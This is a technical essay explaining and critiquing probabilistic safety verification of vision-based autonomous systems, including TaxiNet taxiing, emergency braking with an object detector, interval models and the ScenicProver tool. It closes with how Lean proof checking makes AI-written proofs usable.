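| Redrawn at every step | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

Most of the 3.0% chance of failure in the first row comes from the 10% of starts that may be anywhere. An aircraft certain to start centred and straight has only a 0.9% chance of failure. In the dark, the chance of failure over just 20 steps is high from every starting state, ranging from 26.5% to 82.9%.

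### When the light changes in any order

An operator may not know in advance when the light will change or how long the taxi run will be. Watson and colleagues therefore prove a rule that covers every order of scenarios. It needs a condition φ on the probabilities of the aircraft's possible states, and a number ε, such that two things are true of every scenario:

- If φ holds at the start, the chance of an error during the scenario is at most ε.
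- If φ holds at the start and no error occurs, φ holds again at the end.

Then the chance of an error during any k scenarios, in any order, is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The proof starts with the first scenario, which the system survives with probability at least 1 − ε. If it survives, φ holds again, so the system also survives the second scenario, whichever that is, with probability at least 1 − ε. Multiplying these probabilities shows that it survives all k scenarios with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. The condition φ serves as an inductive invariant like those in Hsieh's proofs, except that it restricts a distribution over states instead of a single state.

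Watson and colleagues illustrate the rule with a system that has two ordinary states and an error state. During a scenario, it fails with probability 0.2 from the first state and 0.1 from the second. Their φ requires that neither state has a probability above 0.7, and they report that a solver confirmed ε = 0.15. That value is too low, because a start with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 satisfies φ but has an error probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. The mistake doesn't affect the rule, and the example works with ε = 0.17, or with a stricter φ that limits the first state's probability to 0.5. The stricter φ also still holds after a scenario without an error: if the first state has probability 0.5 at the start, it has probability 0.47 at the end.

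For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, there is a suitable φ with ε = 0.306. Without any condition on the starting state, ε would have to be 0.829, the chance of failure from the worst state in the dark. Even with ε = 0.306, the chance of failure could be up to 52% after two scenarios and 84% after five. In bright light alone, ε can be 0.01, so the chance of failure over ten scenarios, or 200 steps, is at most 9.6%. The bound is useful only where the network works well in every scenario the operator allows.

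Their second system is a simulated race car modelled on F1Tenth, a competition for small autonomous cars. It senses the track walls with a laser scanner, and a small neural network turns the measurements into an estimate of its position. The scenarios are straight segments, left turns and right turns, each with a limit of 30 steps. The car fails if it hits a wall or runs out of time. From a good start, the results for four segments were:

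| Segments | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Four straights | 0% |
| Four right turns | 6.9% |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 6.0% |
| Four left turns | 33.8% |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 51.4% |

One left turn at the end of the last track is more dangerous than four left turns in a row, presumably because the earlier segments leave the car in a position that suits another right turn but not a left one. The summaries capture this effect because they record where the car ends up, whereas adding up a separate failure rate for each kind of turn would miss it.

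On tracks made only of straights, the rule gives a failure chance of zero at any length, because the permitted starts never lead to an error. With right turns and straights in any order, ε is 0.13. This allows a failure chance of up to 43% over four segments, far above the 6% or 7% for the two fixed tracks, though the rule also has to cover worse starts. When left turns are added, ε rises to 0.74, and the bound is almost uninformative. Watson and colleagues advise taking the computed probabilities "with a grain of salt", since both models greatly simplify the real systems. For example, the car's controller always has correct information about which kind of segment it is on.

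### Do mistakes repeat?

Modeling TaxiNet as a Markov chain requires assuming that, once we know the aircraft's true state, a mistake at one step doesn't change the probability of a mistake at the next. The confusion matrix can't support this assumption because it records how often each mistake occurs in single images, not how often mistakes occur in consecutive images.

In the three-heading example, failure within two steps requires the network to output "left" for a straight aircraft and then "left" for one that points right. The chances of these mistakes are 30.4% and 10.7%, and the Markov chain multiplies them to get 3.3%. But if whatever causes the second mistake, such as a long shadow, always causes the first one too, both occur in 10.7% of runs, over three times as often as the Markov chain predicts. If their causes never coincide, the chance is zero, and the same confusion matrix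 is consistent with all three results.

Light is one cause that persists, and the published results allow a test of its effect. The heading was right for 70% of all the images, 91% of the bright ones and 54% of the dark ones, so about 43% of the images must be bright. If the light stays the same for a whole run and 43% of runs are bright, the average failure chances for the three kinds of start are about 33%, 44% and 44%. If the model redraws the light at every step, they are 31%, 46% and 40%. For this cause and this length of run, the premise that light is redrawn at every step changes the average by only a few percentage points, and not always in the same direction.

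However, the average does not predict the risk of a particular run well. A run from a good start has a 3% chance of failure in bright light and a 55% chance in the dark, and no lighting condition gives the average of 31%. The averages would also diverge in longer runs, because most aircraft in constant bright light would still be on the taxiway long after those with redrawn light had failed.

Separate scenarios remove the error due to light, but Watson and colleagues still assume within each scenario that the light and the aircraft's band determine the probabilities of the reports. An aircraft 1.5 metres right of the line is in the centre band, but only 10 centimetres from its edge, so a small bias in the network could make it report the wrong band at every step until the aircraft moves. Skid marks and worn paint can also affect the reports for many steps. Watson and colleagues leave models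 with continuous positions and gradual changes of light to future work.

The premise also affects the confidence intervals. FACT treats each image as an independent observation, but pictures taken one after another on the same stretch of taxiway show nearly the same scene. If many of the 11,108 images come from such sequences, they contain less information than the same number of independent images would, and the true intervals are wider than the ones FACT computes.

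Anyone with recorded runs can check the premise by comparing, for each true state, how often the network errs just after an error with how often it errs just after a correct report. If the rates differ, they can add the last error to the state of the Markov chain. This makes the chain larger and requires more data for each row, but PRISM can easily handle the extra states.

Worst-case analysis doesn't need the premise, because it covers every sequence of reports, including the same mistake a hundred times in a row. For example, Akinwande and colleagues trained their image generator on simulated runs for taxiing and braking, each with constant light, but in the verified model the light can take any value in its range at every step. A proof for the model also covers constant light, because the light can keep the same value throughout. But an analysis that computes a probability can give too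 low an answer if it lets the light vary independently at each step.

### Images that the data do not represent

All the probabilities also depend on the images being typical of what the aircraft will see. *Closed-loop Analysis* assumes that the images are independent samples from a distribution that doesn't change over time. The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) likewise requires the dataset to reflect the conditions in which the system operates. Păsăreanu replied to several objections on this point in a talk on both methods, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*.

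Păsăreanu argued that even if the data are not representative, the result still describes an average case, and a system should be safe at least in that case. This is a reasonable minimum requirement. A system that fails it needs more work, but passing it is little evidence that the system would be safe on a taxiway with different markings or weather.

Păsăreanu also proposed leaving the probabilities as unknowns and calculating which values would make the system safe enough. In the three-heading example, the chance of failure within four steps stays below 1% if the network reports "left" at most about 1% of the time when the aircraft points right, which is a tenth of the measured rate. This gives engineers a target that doesn't depend on the dataset, although they still need representative images to check whether the network meets it.

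For rare events, Păsăreanu suggested stratified sampling, which means dividing the conditions into groups and taking enough samples from each. If standing water appears in one image in 5,000, a random set of 11,108 images will contain about two examples, but testers can deliberately collect 300 and weight the results by how often water occurs. This works only for conditions that somebody has thought to list.

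The proposal was to use a detector as a run-time guard against unfamiliar inputs, so that the aircraft discards images unlike those in the training data. Similarly, a robustness certifier could reject images where a tiny change, perhaps made by an attacker, would alter the network's output. These guards move part of the problem to another component. A detector also misses some unfamiliar images, and testers need examples of images that their data lack to measure how many.

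A guard can also make the network's uncertainty explicit. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) trains a smaller network to recognise 15 states of a simulated taxiing aircraft and calibrates it by conformal prediction. The calibration replaces the single reported state with a set that has a chosen probability of containing the true state, and the set is larger when the network is less certain about an image. As with the conformal error bounds for cars and robots, the probability holds only for images like those used in the calibration.

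## Emergency braking with an object detector

A measured error rate can be lower than the true one, and a small difference in the rate can greatly change the chance of an accident. Suppose a car gets four images of an obstacle while it still has room to stop, and one detection is enough to make it brake. In a test, its detector found the obstacle in 18 of 20 images. If its miss rate really is 10%, it misses all four images with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. But a detector with a miss rate of 28% would do at least this well in about 5% of such tests, and it misses all four images with probability 0.28⁴, or about 1 in 160.

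Even an exact average miss rate can mislead. Suppose the rate averages 10% over a 20-metre stretch of road but is 20% at the far end. If all four images come from the far end, the probability that the detector misses the object in all of them is 1 in 625, compared with 1 in 10,000 at the average rate.

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) designed a perception model that allows for both errors. Their car approaches a stationary obstacle and must stop more than 5 metres away from it. The car doesn't brake unless a neural network, YOLO11, detects the obstacle in the camera image. After a detection, the controller compares two numbers with fixed thresholds. The first is the time to a collision at the present speed. The second is the distance that would be left after full braking, divided by the distance the car covers in a driver's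 two-second reaction time. The car brakes lightly if one number is below its threshold and fully if both are. The controller uses the exact distance and speed, so only the detection is uncertain.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

A Markov decision process is a Markov chain in which a state can have several possible sets of transition probabilities, and something other than chance determines which set applies. Here the choice of set represents details the model doesn't specify, such as the car's exact position within a grid cell. In an interval Markov decision process, each transition also has a range of probabilities instead of a single value.

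The analysis works backwards from the end of the run. In each state, it uses the choice and the probabilities that make a collision most likely, and the probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose a state has three outcomes, listed from worst to best, with ranges of 10–30%, 20–50% and 40–60%. The lower limits add up to 70%. The remaining 30% goes to the worst outcome until it reaches its upper limit, then to the next, which gives probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. A detector has only two outcomes, so if a miss is worse and the detection rate is between 70% and 90%, the analysis uses 70%.

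### From test images to intervals

Cleaveland and colleagues start with images for which they know the true distance and whether the detector found the obstacle. They build the perception model in three steps:

1. Divide the distances into bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of images.
2. In each bin, compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to all the data by logistic regression, and find how much the curve changes across each bin. Extend the bin's interval by this amount in both directions.

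All the intervals have to be right at once. If each of ten bins had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 50%. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore divide the permitted failure probability equally, so for 95% confidence overall, each of the ten bins gets an interval with 99.5% confidence. Dividing a failure probability of 5% by ten widens Hoeffding's two-sided margin by only 27%, and dividing it by 1,000 widens it by only 70%. Dividing the images among ten bins widens the margin much more, because a tenth of the images makes it 3.2 times as wide.

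The failure probability doesn't have to be divided equally among the transitions. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) assigns little or none of it to transitions that barely affect the answer. Together with better intervals, this reduced the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100.

### Joining the detector to the car

A second model covers the controller and the car's motion. Its states are cells of distance and speed, and for each report from the detector it lists every cell the car could enter next. In the combined model, the detector's intervals give the probability of each report, and the motion model gives the possible moves that follow. If a cell overlaps two perception bins, the model allows the rates of both.

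The cells also make the result less precise. Suppose they are 2 metres long and the car covers 1 metre per step. A car 20 to 22 metres away will be 19 to 21 metres away after one step, either in the same cell or in the next. In the worst case, the modelled car enters a new cell at every step and covers 20 metres in ten steps, while the real car covers 10. Cleaveland and colleagues note that because of such choices, the model gives a range of collision probabilities even when every detection rate is a single number.

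Their theorem concerns the lowest and highest probabilities of safety in the combined model. With at least the chosen confidence, the true probability lies between them. This requires six conditions:

1. The motion model allows every move that the real car can make.
2. The controller has no memory, so the current state and report determine its command.
3. The chance of a detection depends only on the current state, which the experiments reduce to distance, and not on earlier reports.
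4. The test images are independent samples from the conditions in which the car will drive.
5. In every bin, the enlargement is at least the difference between the highest and lowest true detection rates.
6. Every transition that the model treats as possible has a lower limit above zero.

Cleaveland and colleagues state the conditions on the motion model and the enlargement as assumptions. The other conditions come from their definitions or from the Clopper-Pearson formula.

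The proof starts with a single bin, whose Clopper-Pearson interval contains the bin's average detection rate with the stated confidence. The average lies between the lowest and highest rates in the bin, so if these differ by at most δ, every rate is within δ of the average. Extending the interval by δ at both ends therefore covers every rate in the bin. Adding up the bins' failure probabilities shows that all the extended intervals are correct at once with the chosen confidence. When they are, the combined model allows every move the real car can make, with the same probability. By induction on the number of steps left, the worst case in the model is then at least as dangerous as the real system.

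The condition on the enlargement is the hardest to check, because nobody knows the true rates inside a bin. Cleaveland and colleagues take it to require that the true rates follow some curve of the S-shaped family, and report that it largely held in their experiments. Even if the condition holds, the fitted curve can be flatter than the true one because it comes from the same limited data, and the stated confidence doesn't include this error.

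The condition on lower limits concerns the solver. In an endless run, an event eventually happens if it has any fixed positive probability and never happens if its probability is zero, so algorithms for interval models must distinguish possible transitions from impossible ones. The enlargement can push a lower limit to zero or below. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a similar problem in models of nonlinear motion, where a cautious estimate of the reachable states adds transitions that never occurred in the data. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) replaces zero with a small positive number, which is safe only if the true probability is at least that large. For braking, the problem is minor because the car stops or collides within a known number of steps and the backward calculation can handle zeros.

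The ranges also relax the assumption that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Since the probability can change at every step of the analysis, a range of 80–95% covers a detector whose detection rate falls to 82% after a miss. It doesn't cover a detector that misses a dark car once and then keeps missing it until the crash.

### A small braking example

A car is 48 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 16 metres per second. It takes one image per second. After each detection, it spends one more second at its old speed and then slows by 8 metres per second. Without a detection, it keeps its speed.

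If the detector finds the obstacle at 48 metres, the car is next 32 metres away and travelling at 8 metres per second. It then needs one more detection, at 32, 24 or 16 metres. If the detector misses the obstacle at 48 metres, the car reaches 32 metres at full speed and needs detections at both 32 and 16 metres. With m₄₈ for the miss rate at 48 metres, and so on, the probability of a collision is

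(1 − m₄₈) m₃₂ m₂₄ m₁₆ + m₄₈ (m₃₂ + (1 − m₃₂) m₁₆).

Suppose the true miss rate at distance d is 1/(1 + exp((55 − d)/10)). It is 33% at 48 metres, 9% at 32, 4% at 24 and 2% at 16, so the true probability of a collision is 3.6%.

The testers don't know this curve. They have 1,500 images spread evenly over 60 metres, and they divide them into three bands. A typical sample would look like this:

| Distance | Detections | Measured miss rate | Upper limit | After enlargement |
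|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60 m | 307 of 500 | 38.6% | 43% | 87% |
| 20–40 m | 457 of 500 | 8.6% | 12% | 27% |
| 0–20 m | 494 of 500 | 1.2% | 2.7% | 5% |

The upper limits all hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. An extra detection can't cause a collision here, so each of the three bands can use its full third of the 5% allowed error probability on the upper limit. The enlargement for each band is the change in the true curve across that band, which is 44, 15 and 2.5 percentage points respectively.

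With the measured rates, the formula gives a collision probability of 3.7%. This is almost exactly right, but the testers cannot know that. The upper limits give 6%, and the enlarged limits give 27%. Most of the looseness comes from the enlargement, because the bands are so wide that the detector behaves very differently at their two ends.

Narrower bands reduce the enlargement but leave fewer images in each band. The next table repeats the calculation with the same 1,500 images. The last column shows the result with unlimited images, when only the enlargement remains.

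| Band width | Images per band | Upper limits alone | With enlargement | Enlargement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 500 | 6% | 27% | 22% |
| 10 m | 250 | 8% | 18% | 12% |
| 5 m | 125 | 11% | 17% | 7% |
| 2 m | 50 | 23% | 26% | 6% |

Bands of 5 metres give the best bound, which is still almost five times the true probability. Collecting more images would tighten the bound only slowly. The enlargement is roughly proportional to the band's width, while the statistical margin is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of images in the band. At the best width, both shrink as one over the cube root of the total number of images, so making the bound half as loose takes about eight times as many images. If the detection rate also depended on a second quantity, such as the angle to the obstacle, the same improvement would take 16 times as many.

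The bins could be narrow where the rate changes quickly and wide where it hardly changes. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, had to divide up the states in a similar way to bound the size of perception errors. Their lab at the University of Florida reports constructing the division with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions.

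### Two detectors

Cleaveland and colleagues first tested their method on a synthetic detector with known detection rates. The rate is 18% at 50 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 82% at 20 metres. They then used YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To measure YOLO11's detection rates, they drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second from about 210 metres away, which produced 181,000 images.

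In both experiments, the braking car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. This is a hard test because a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it must stop 5 metres from the obstacle, it has only one second to begin full braking. In CARLA, the car crashed in 330 of 500 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 62% to 70% for the probability of a collision.

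The table shows when each method's computed range contained the safety probability found by simulation.

| Perception model | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rates treated as exact | Much like intervals alone, with narrower ranges | Never |
| Intervals without enlargement | Only with very small bins | Only with small bins |
| Confidence intervals of the fitted curve | Almost the same result as with the true rates | Not with small bins |
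| Intervals with enlargement | At every bin width | At every bin width |

The fitted curve did well on the synthetic detector because the true rates had exactly that shape. YOLO11's rates did not, which is a good reason to use the curve only for the enlargement.

On the synthetic detector, the range still contained the true value when Cleaveland and colleagues reduced the enlargement to 70%. The full enlargement makes each interval more than twice as wide as the true range of rates, because it allows for an average at either end of that range. When images are spread evenly over a bin and the rate changes steadily, the average is near the middle of the range, and about half the enlargement would be enough.

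A range can contain the true value just because it is wide, and Cleaveland and colleagues describe their bounds for larger bins as "quite conservative". Testing the method on a car that crashes in two runs out of three also doesn't show whether it could certify a safe car. In the small example with 5-metre bands, to show that the probability of a collision is below 0.1% whatever the miss rate at 48 metres, we would have to show that the miss rates at 32 and 16 metres add up to less than 0.1%. Even if no enlargement were needed, this would take about 11,000 images in each of the two bands, with no misses. The CARLA data has only about 4,300 images per 5 metres.

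Those images are also not independent. Each run contributed about nine of them to every 5-metre stretch, taken about 60 centimetres apart. If the detector tends to succeed or fail on all nine together, each stretch has only about 500 independent observations, and the intervals should be about three times as wide. The enlargement may have hidden this problem in the experiment. A simple remedy is to use one random image per run in each stretch.

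### Using the intervals while driving

The braking study uses its intervals to evaluate a finished system. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses similar intervals during operation, in a shield that blocks actions too likely to be unsafe. The shield has no direct access to the true state, so it tracks the probability of each state. Because the detector's error rates are ranges, these probabilities are ranges too.

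Their two-state example could describe a road that is either clear or blocked. Suppose the probability that it is clear is between 40% and 60%. On a clear road, the detector reports "clear" 70–90% of the time, and on a blocked road 20–40% of the time. After one report of "clear", the lowest possible probability that the road is clear is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

and by the same calculation with the most favourable values, the highest is 0.87. If the shield requires a probability of at least 0.6 that an action is safe, it doesn't let the car drive on. With the middle value of every range, the probability would be 0.73, and the shield would have allowed it.

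Scarbro and Mangal also give a reason for measuring error rates separately for each state. A new controller changes how often the system visits each state, but not the chance of a mistake in a given state. The change in visits can invalidate a guarantee based on an overall error rate, such as the one conformal prediction usually gives. This is why Cleaveland and colleagues could measure YOLO11's error rates at a constant 6 m/s and apply them to a car braking from 20 m/s, provided that speed and braking don't affect the detector's input images.

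The shield was tested on four simulated systems, including a taxiing aircraft based on TaxiNet. After every report, the shield solves a series of optimisation problems to update the ranges, which took too long on the largest models. A faster version samples possible error rates from the intervals instead. It handles larger models but can miss the worst combination, so it doesn't have the same guarantee.

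## Combining Lean proofs and simulation tests in ScenicProver

The braking study covers one detector and one car, but a real vehicle has several sensors, software that reconciles their readings, a controller and brakes. Engineers can prove properties of a short program, but they can only test a camera, and for a radar they may have to rely on the manufacturer's word. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) describes a tool that accepts all three kinds of evidence and computes a single lower bound on the probability that the system is safe.

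ScenicProver builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes. A tester can specify, for example, that another car drives ahead in the same lane, and that that car's width and the weather vary at random. Each sample from the program is a concrete scene that a simulator can run, so the program defines the distribution of test scenes.

### Contracts over a whole run

A component in ScenicProver has named inputs and outputs. It can be a few lines of readable code, a black box, or a group of smaller components. The assumption and guarantee in its contract are statements about a whole run, written in a form of linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. One component of the braking car is a safety filter that can override the throttle. Its guarantee is that if the next measured distance is at most a fixed buffer plus 10 centimetres,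 the next throttle command is always full braking.

In ScenicProver, the probability of a contract is the share of runs that satisfy it under the test distribution, whereas Hsieh's precision describes a single percept. One bad reading among hundreds can make the whole run fail, so the tests already account for errors that persist from one step to the next. However, "always" only means until the end of the simulated run, so a bound for short runs gives little information about long ones.

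A run also satisfies a contract if it breaks the assumption. The main braking contract assumes that neither car ever exceeds 5.4 metres per second, about 19 kilometres an hour, and that the following car starts from rest, so a collision at 50 kilometres an hour would not violate it. To find the probability that the car keeps its distance, one has to subtract the probability that a run breaks the assumption from the probability that it satisfies the contract.

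### Tests, proofs and assumptions

To test a contract, ScenicProver samples scenes, simulates each one to the end and counts the runs that satisfy the contract. It then computes a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. The tool sets the number of tests in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good would make the bound too high.

For a proof, the tool translates the component's code and its contract into Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The user supplies the proof. If Lean accepts it, the contract has probability 1 and holds for every possible run, not just runs from the test distribution. The tool can translate only code without loops that uses arithmetic and a few other functions, such as minimum, maximum and rounding. A Scenic program can contain any Python code, and translating all of that into Lean would be very difficult.

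The third option is to declare that a contract holds with a given probability and confidence. Vin and colleagues intend this for manufacturers' guarantees and for parts of the argument that engineers have yet to support. The tool prints its result as an assurance case, a tree that traces the final probability back to every test, proof and assumption. Readers can easily see which parts of the argument are assumed rather than tested or proved.

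### How the probabilities combine

Suppose a sensor satisfies its contract in at least a share p of runs, and the brakes satisfy theirs in at least a share q. The sensor fails in at most 1 − p of runs and the brakes in at most 1 − q, so at least one of them fails in at most (1 − p) + (1 − q). Both contracts therefore hold with probability at least

p + q − 1.

This rule holds whether or not the two kinds of failure tend to occur together. ScenicProver uses it to compose the contracts of different components and to join two contracts for the same component.

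If ten contracts each hold with probability 99%, the rule gives 90% for all ten together, because each contract can add one percentage point to the probability of failure. Independent failures would give 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the rule is only slightly conservative here. It is much more conservative for 100 such contracts, where it gives zero and independence would give 37%. For the rule to give 99% with ten contracts, each must hold with probability 99.9%. Establishing that by testing alone, at 99.9% confidence, takes about 6,900 runs without a failure for each contract.

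The confidences multiply, so two bounds with 99.9% confidence are both correct with confidence 0.999 × 0.999, or 99.8%. Vin and colleagues assume for this step that all the evidence is independent, but they also point out that one simulation can serve as evidence for several contracts, and bounds computed from the same runs are not independent. The assumption is hardly needed, because applying the p + q − 1 rule to the confidences also gives 99.8% and doesn't require independence. Cleaveland and colleagues in effect did this for their distance bins.

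A declared confidence is harder to interpret, because confidence describes a sampling procedure. An engineer who declares from judgement that the brakes work "with 99.9% confidence" has not described any procedure, so the combined figure is vague too.

Refinement replaces a contract with a weaker one. A sensor that is always accurate to 10 centimetres is also always accurate to 50, so any probability established for the first contract holds for the second. Formally, the stronger contract must not assume more than the weaker one, and every run that satisfies the stronger contract must also satisfy the weaker one. ScenicProver uses a program called Pacti for many refinements, and the user can prove the rest in Lean. The most important refinement is from the combined component contracts to the safety property, which serves the same purpose as the invariant proof in Hsieh's method.

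Vin and colleagues introduce a new operation, the weak merge, for contracts that cover the same component under different conditions. Suppose the first contract's conditions occur in a share s of runs, and the contract holds there with probability p₁. In the remaining runs, the second contract holds with probability p₂. The merged contract then holds with probability at least

s p₁ + (1 − s) p₂.

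If engineers can prove the first contract for half of all scenes and tests give 98% for the other half, the result is 99%.

In practice the tool doesn't need the value of s. It samples scenes as usual and checks each one against the conditions of the proved contract before simulating it. If the scene meets them, the tool counts it as a success without simulating it. It simulates the rest, then computes the bound from the total. This requires conditions that are visible at the start and don't change, such as the weather or the width of the car ahead. A condition like "the car ahead never brakes hard" would not save any simulation, because only the finished run shows whether it was true.

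### Emergency braking with three sensors

In the first study, one car follows another and must always stay more than 5 metres behind it. A radar, a laser and a camera measure the distance. Each simulated sensor takes the true distance and adds an error. The radar sometimes reads too high when the car ahead is narrow, the laser sometimes reads too low in rain or snow, and the camera has small random errors. The study uses no images or neural network, so it tries out the rules for combining evidence but doesn't test them on learned perception.

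A filter is meant to pass on the median of the three readings. The median of three numbers never falls outside the range between any two of them. If the radar and the laser are both within 10 centimetres of the true value, so is the median, whatever the camera reports.

Vin and colleagues assume that the manufacturers guarantee this accuracy for the radar when the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and for the laser in two of the weather settings. Both conditions hold in about 35% of scenes. For those scenes, they use a Lean proof to show that the filter produces an accurate distance given the two guarantees, and they run all their simulations on the other 65%.

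The safety filter's contract has a Lean proof. For the brakes, the study assumes that a full braking command slows the car by 0.9 metres per second at each step, with a probability of at least 99% and 99.9% confidence. At that rate, a car at its top speed stops in six steps. The study also assumes that the speedometer is exact. A final Lean proof shows that a car with these components, starting from rest beyond the buffer, never comes within 5 metres of the car ahead.

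After eight hours of simulation, the bound on the whole system was 94.59% with the weak merge and 91.55% without it, both at 99.8% confidence. Each bound is the bound on perception minus one percentage point for the brakes.

### A drone flying beside a wall

In the second study, an inspection drone flying in wind has to stay more than 1 metre from both a wall and the floor. It has two estimates of its position, one from satellite navigation and one from visual-inertial odometry, which tracks the drone's movement with a camera and motion sensors. The software calculates the clearance from each estimate and uses the smaller value.

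It then limits how fast the drone may approach. The limit in metres per second is the estimated clearance in metres minus 3.2, capped at 2 for the wall and 1.5 for the floor. At an estimated 4.2 metres from the wall, the drone may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and at 3.2 metres it may not approach.

The analysis assumes that the satellite position is accurate to within 30 centimetres when reception is good, and that the odometry is equally accurate in horizontal winds of up to 6 metres per second. Another assumption covers how closely the drone follows its commands when the crosswind is at most 5 metres per second and the vertical wind at most 2. These conditions all hold in about 53% of scenes. Eight hours of simulation gave a bound of 99.81% with the weak merge and 99.61% without it, at 99.9% confidence.

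The drone never violated its contract in either set of simulations, even in poor conditions. This may be because the controller aims to stay 2.2 metres further away than the contract requires, which is more than the model's largest satellite error of 1.5 metres.

### What the assumed guarantees contribute

The appendix of *ScenicProver* lists the counts behind the bounds. This table leaves out samples that the tool rejected.

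| | Braking, baseline | Braking, weak merge | Drone, baseline | Drone, weak merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 3,594 | 3,643 | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Scenes counted without simulation | 0 | 1,876 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 | 0 | 0 |
| Bound on the system | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.61% | 99.81% |

For the braking car, the share of successes rose from 93.88% to 96.43%, which accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.0 points gained. The other 0.5 comes from a narrower statistical margin. If the tool had counted the covered scenes as successes without moving any simulation time to the others, the bound would still have been about 94.4%, given the failure rate it found in the uncovered scenes. Moving simulation time therefore contributed only about 0.2 points, and the assumed sensor guarantees contributed the rest. More simulation could not have made up the difference, because at a success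 rate of 93.88% the baseline's bound can never exceed 92.9%.

The counts also cast doubt on the guarantees. If perception never failed in covered scenes, the baseline should have had a failure rate of about 3.6% (197 out of 5,519), but its rate on the same scenario was 6.1%. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The baseline's runs give an upper limit of about 95.1% on the accuracy of perception, at 99.9% confidence, which contradicts the weak merge's lower limit of 95.59% at the same confidence.

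The simplest explanation is that the simulated radar or laser sometimes errs by more than 10 centimetres where the guarantee rules this out. A failure rate of about 7.5% in the covered scenes would fit the counts. The radar is less likely to fail as the car ahead gets wider, but its chance of failure may not reach zero at 1.8 metres. The setup may also have changed between the two analyses. Simulating 300 of the skipped scenes would take about 35 minutes and would probably show whether the guarantee holds, since a 7.5% failure rate would produce more than 20 failures and a true guarantee would produce none. Such a check would be worth running whenever a weak merge relies on a declared guarantee.

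The braking baseline is also weaker than it may seem. Vin and colleagues present their results as an improvement on testing the system as a whole, but their baseline uses the same proofs and the same one-point deduction for the brakes, and it counts runs in which the measured distance was ever off by more than 10 centimetres, rather than runs in which the car got too close. Many of those errors may have been harmless. If testers had counted only violations of the 5-metre limit and found none in the 3,594 runs, the bound would have been 99.8%, with no assumption about the brakes. With up to about 150 violations, direct testing would still have matched the 94.59%. The paper doesn't report the number of violations, so the braking study doesn't show that the combined argument beats a direct test.

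The drone study does make a direct comparison, because its baseline checks the drone's clearance itself. Neither analysis had any failures, so the guarantees did not raise the success rate. They helped only by letting the tool skip simulations, so that it counted 3,718 scenes in the time it took to simulate 1,738. Plain testing would have taken about 17 hours instead of 8 to reach the same bound, but the result would not have depended on any assumption about the sensors or the drone's response to commands.

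The drone's gain also disappears if the guarantees fail in 0.4% of covered scenes, because the combined bound then falls to about 99.6%, the same as the baseline's. A declared guarantee can therefore replace simulation only if the evidence for it is stronger than the result engineers want from it. For the drone, nine more hours of simulation looks like the better choice. Relying on guarantees would make more sense if each run took hours, or if the failures were too rare for the simulator to find.

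### Cheap proofs and expensive premises

Vin and colleagues wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took them "significant time". Some were hard. The final refinement, for example, involves nonlinear arithmetic with rounding, for which no algorithm can decide every case. They describe the drone study as similarly complex, but Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote the proofs for it in a few minutes. They don't say exactly how long the handwritten proofs took, and they had presumably learned from the first study how to set up the second, but the reduction in effort is still very large.

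The AI that writes the proofs doesn't have to be reliable, because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove directly from the contracts and Lean checks the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates part of a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

Proofs of this kind used to require a specialist. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Claude Code was new, describes them as slow and error-prone even for experts. At the time, Claude Code could complete many difficult steps but needed a person to manage the project. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* described how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, largely on its own. The following month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*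 presented proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner Theorem say such work previously took experts years.

The software project's proofs were easier to specify than proofs about a vehicle would be. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that programs built for fuzz testing, which feeds software large numbers of unusual inputs, exit normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Almost every program should have this property, and the test programs already existed. An inspection drone has no comparable property, so somebody has to decide that 30 centimetres is the right error bound, that it applies in winds of up to 6 metres per second, and that the drone must stay more than 1 metre from a wall. The proofs about the libraries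 also depend on a model of the processor and the operating system, but engineers wrote specifications for both, and nobody has written one for gusts beside a wall.

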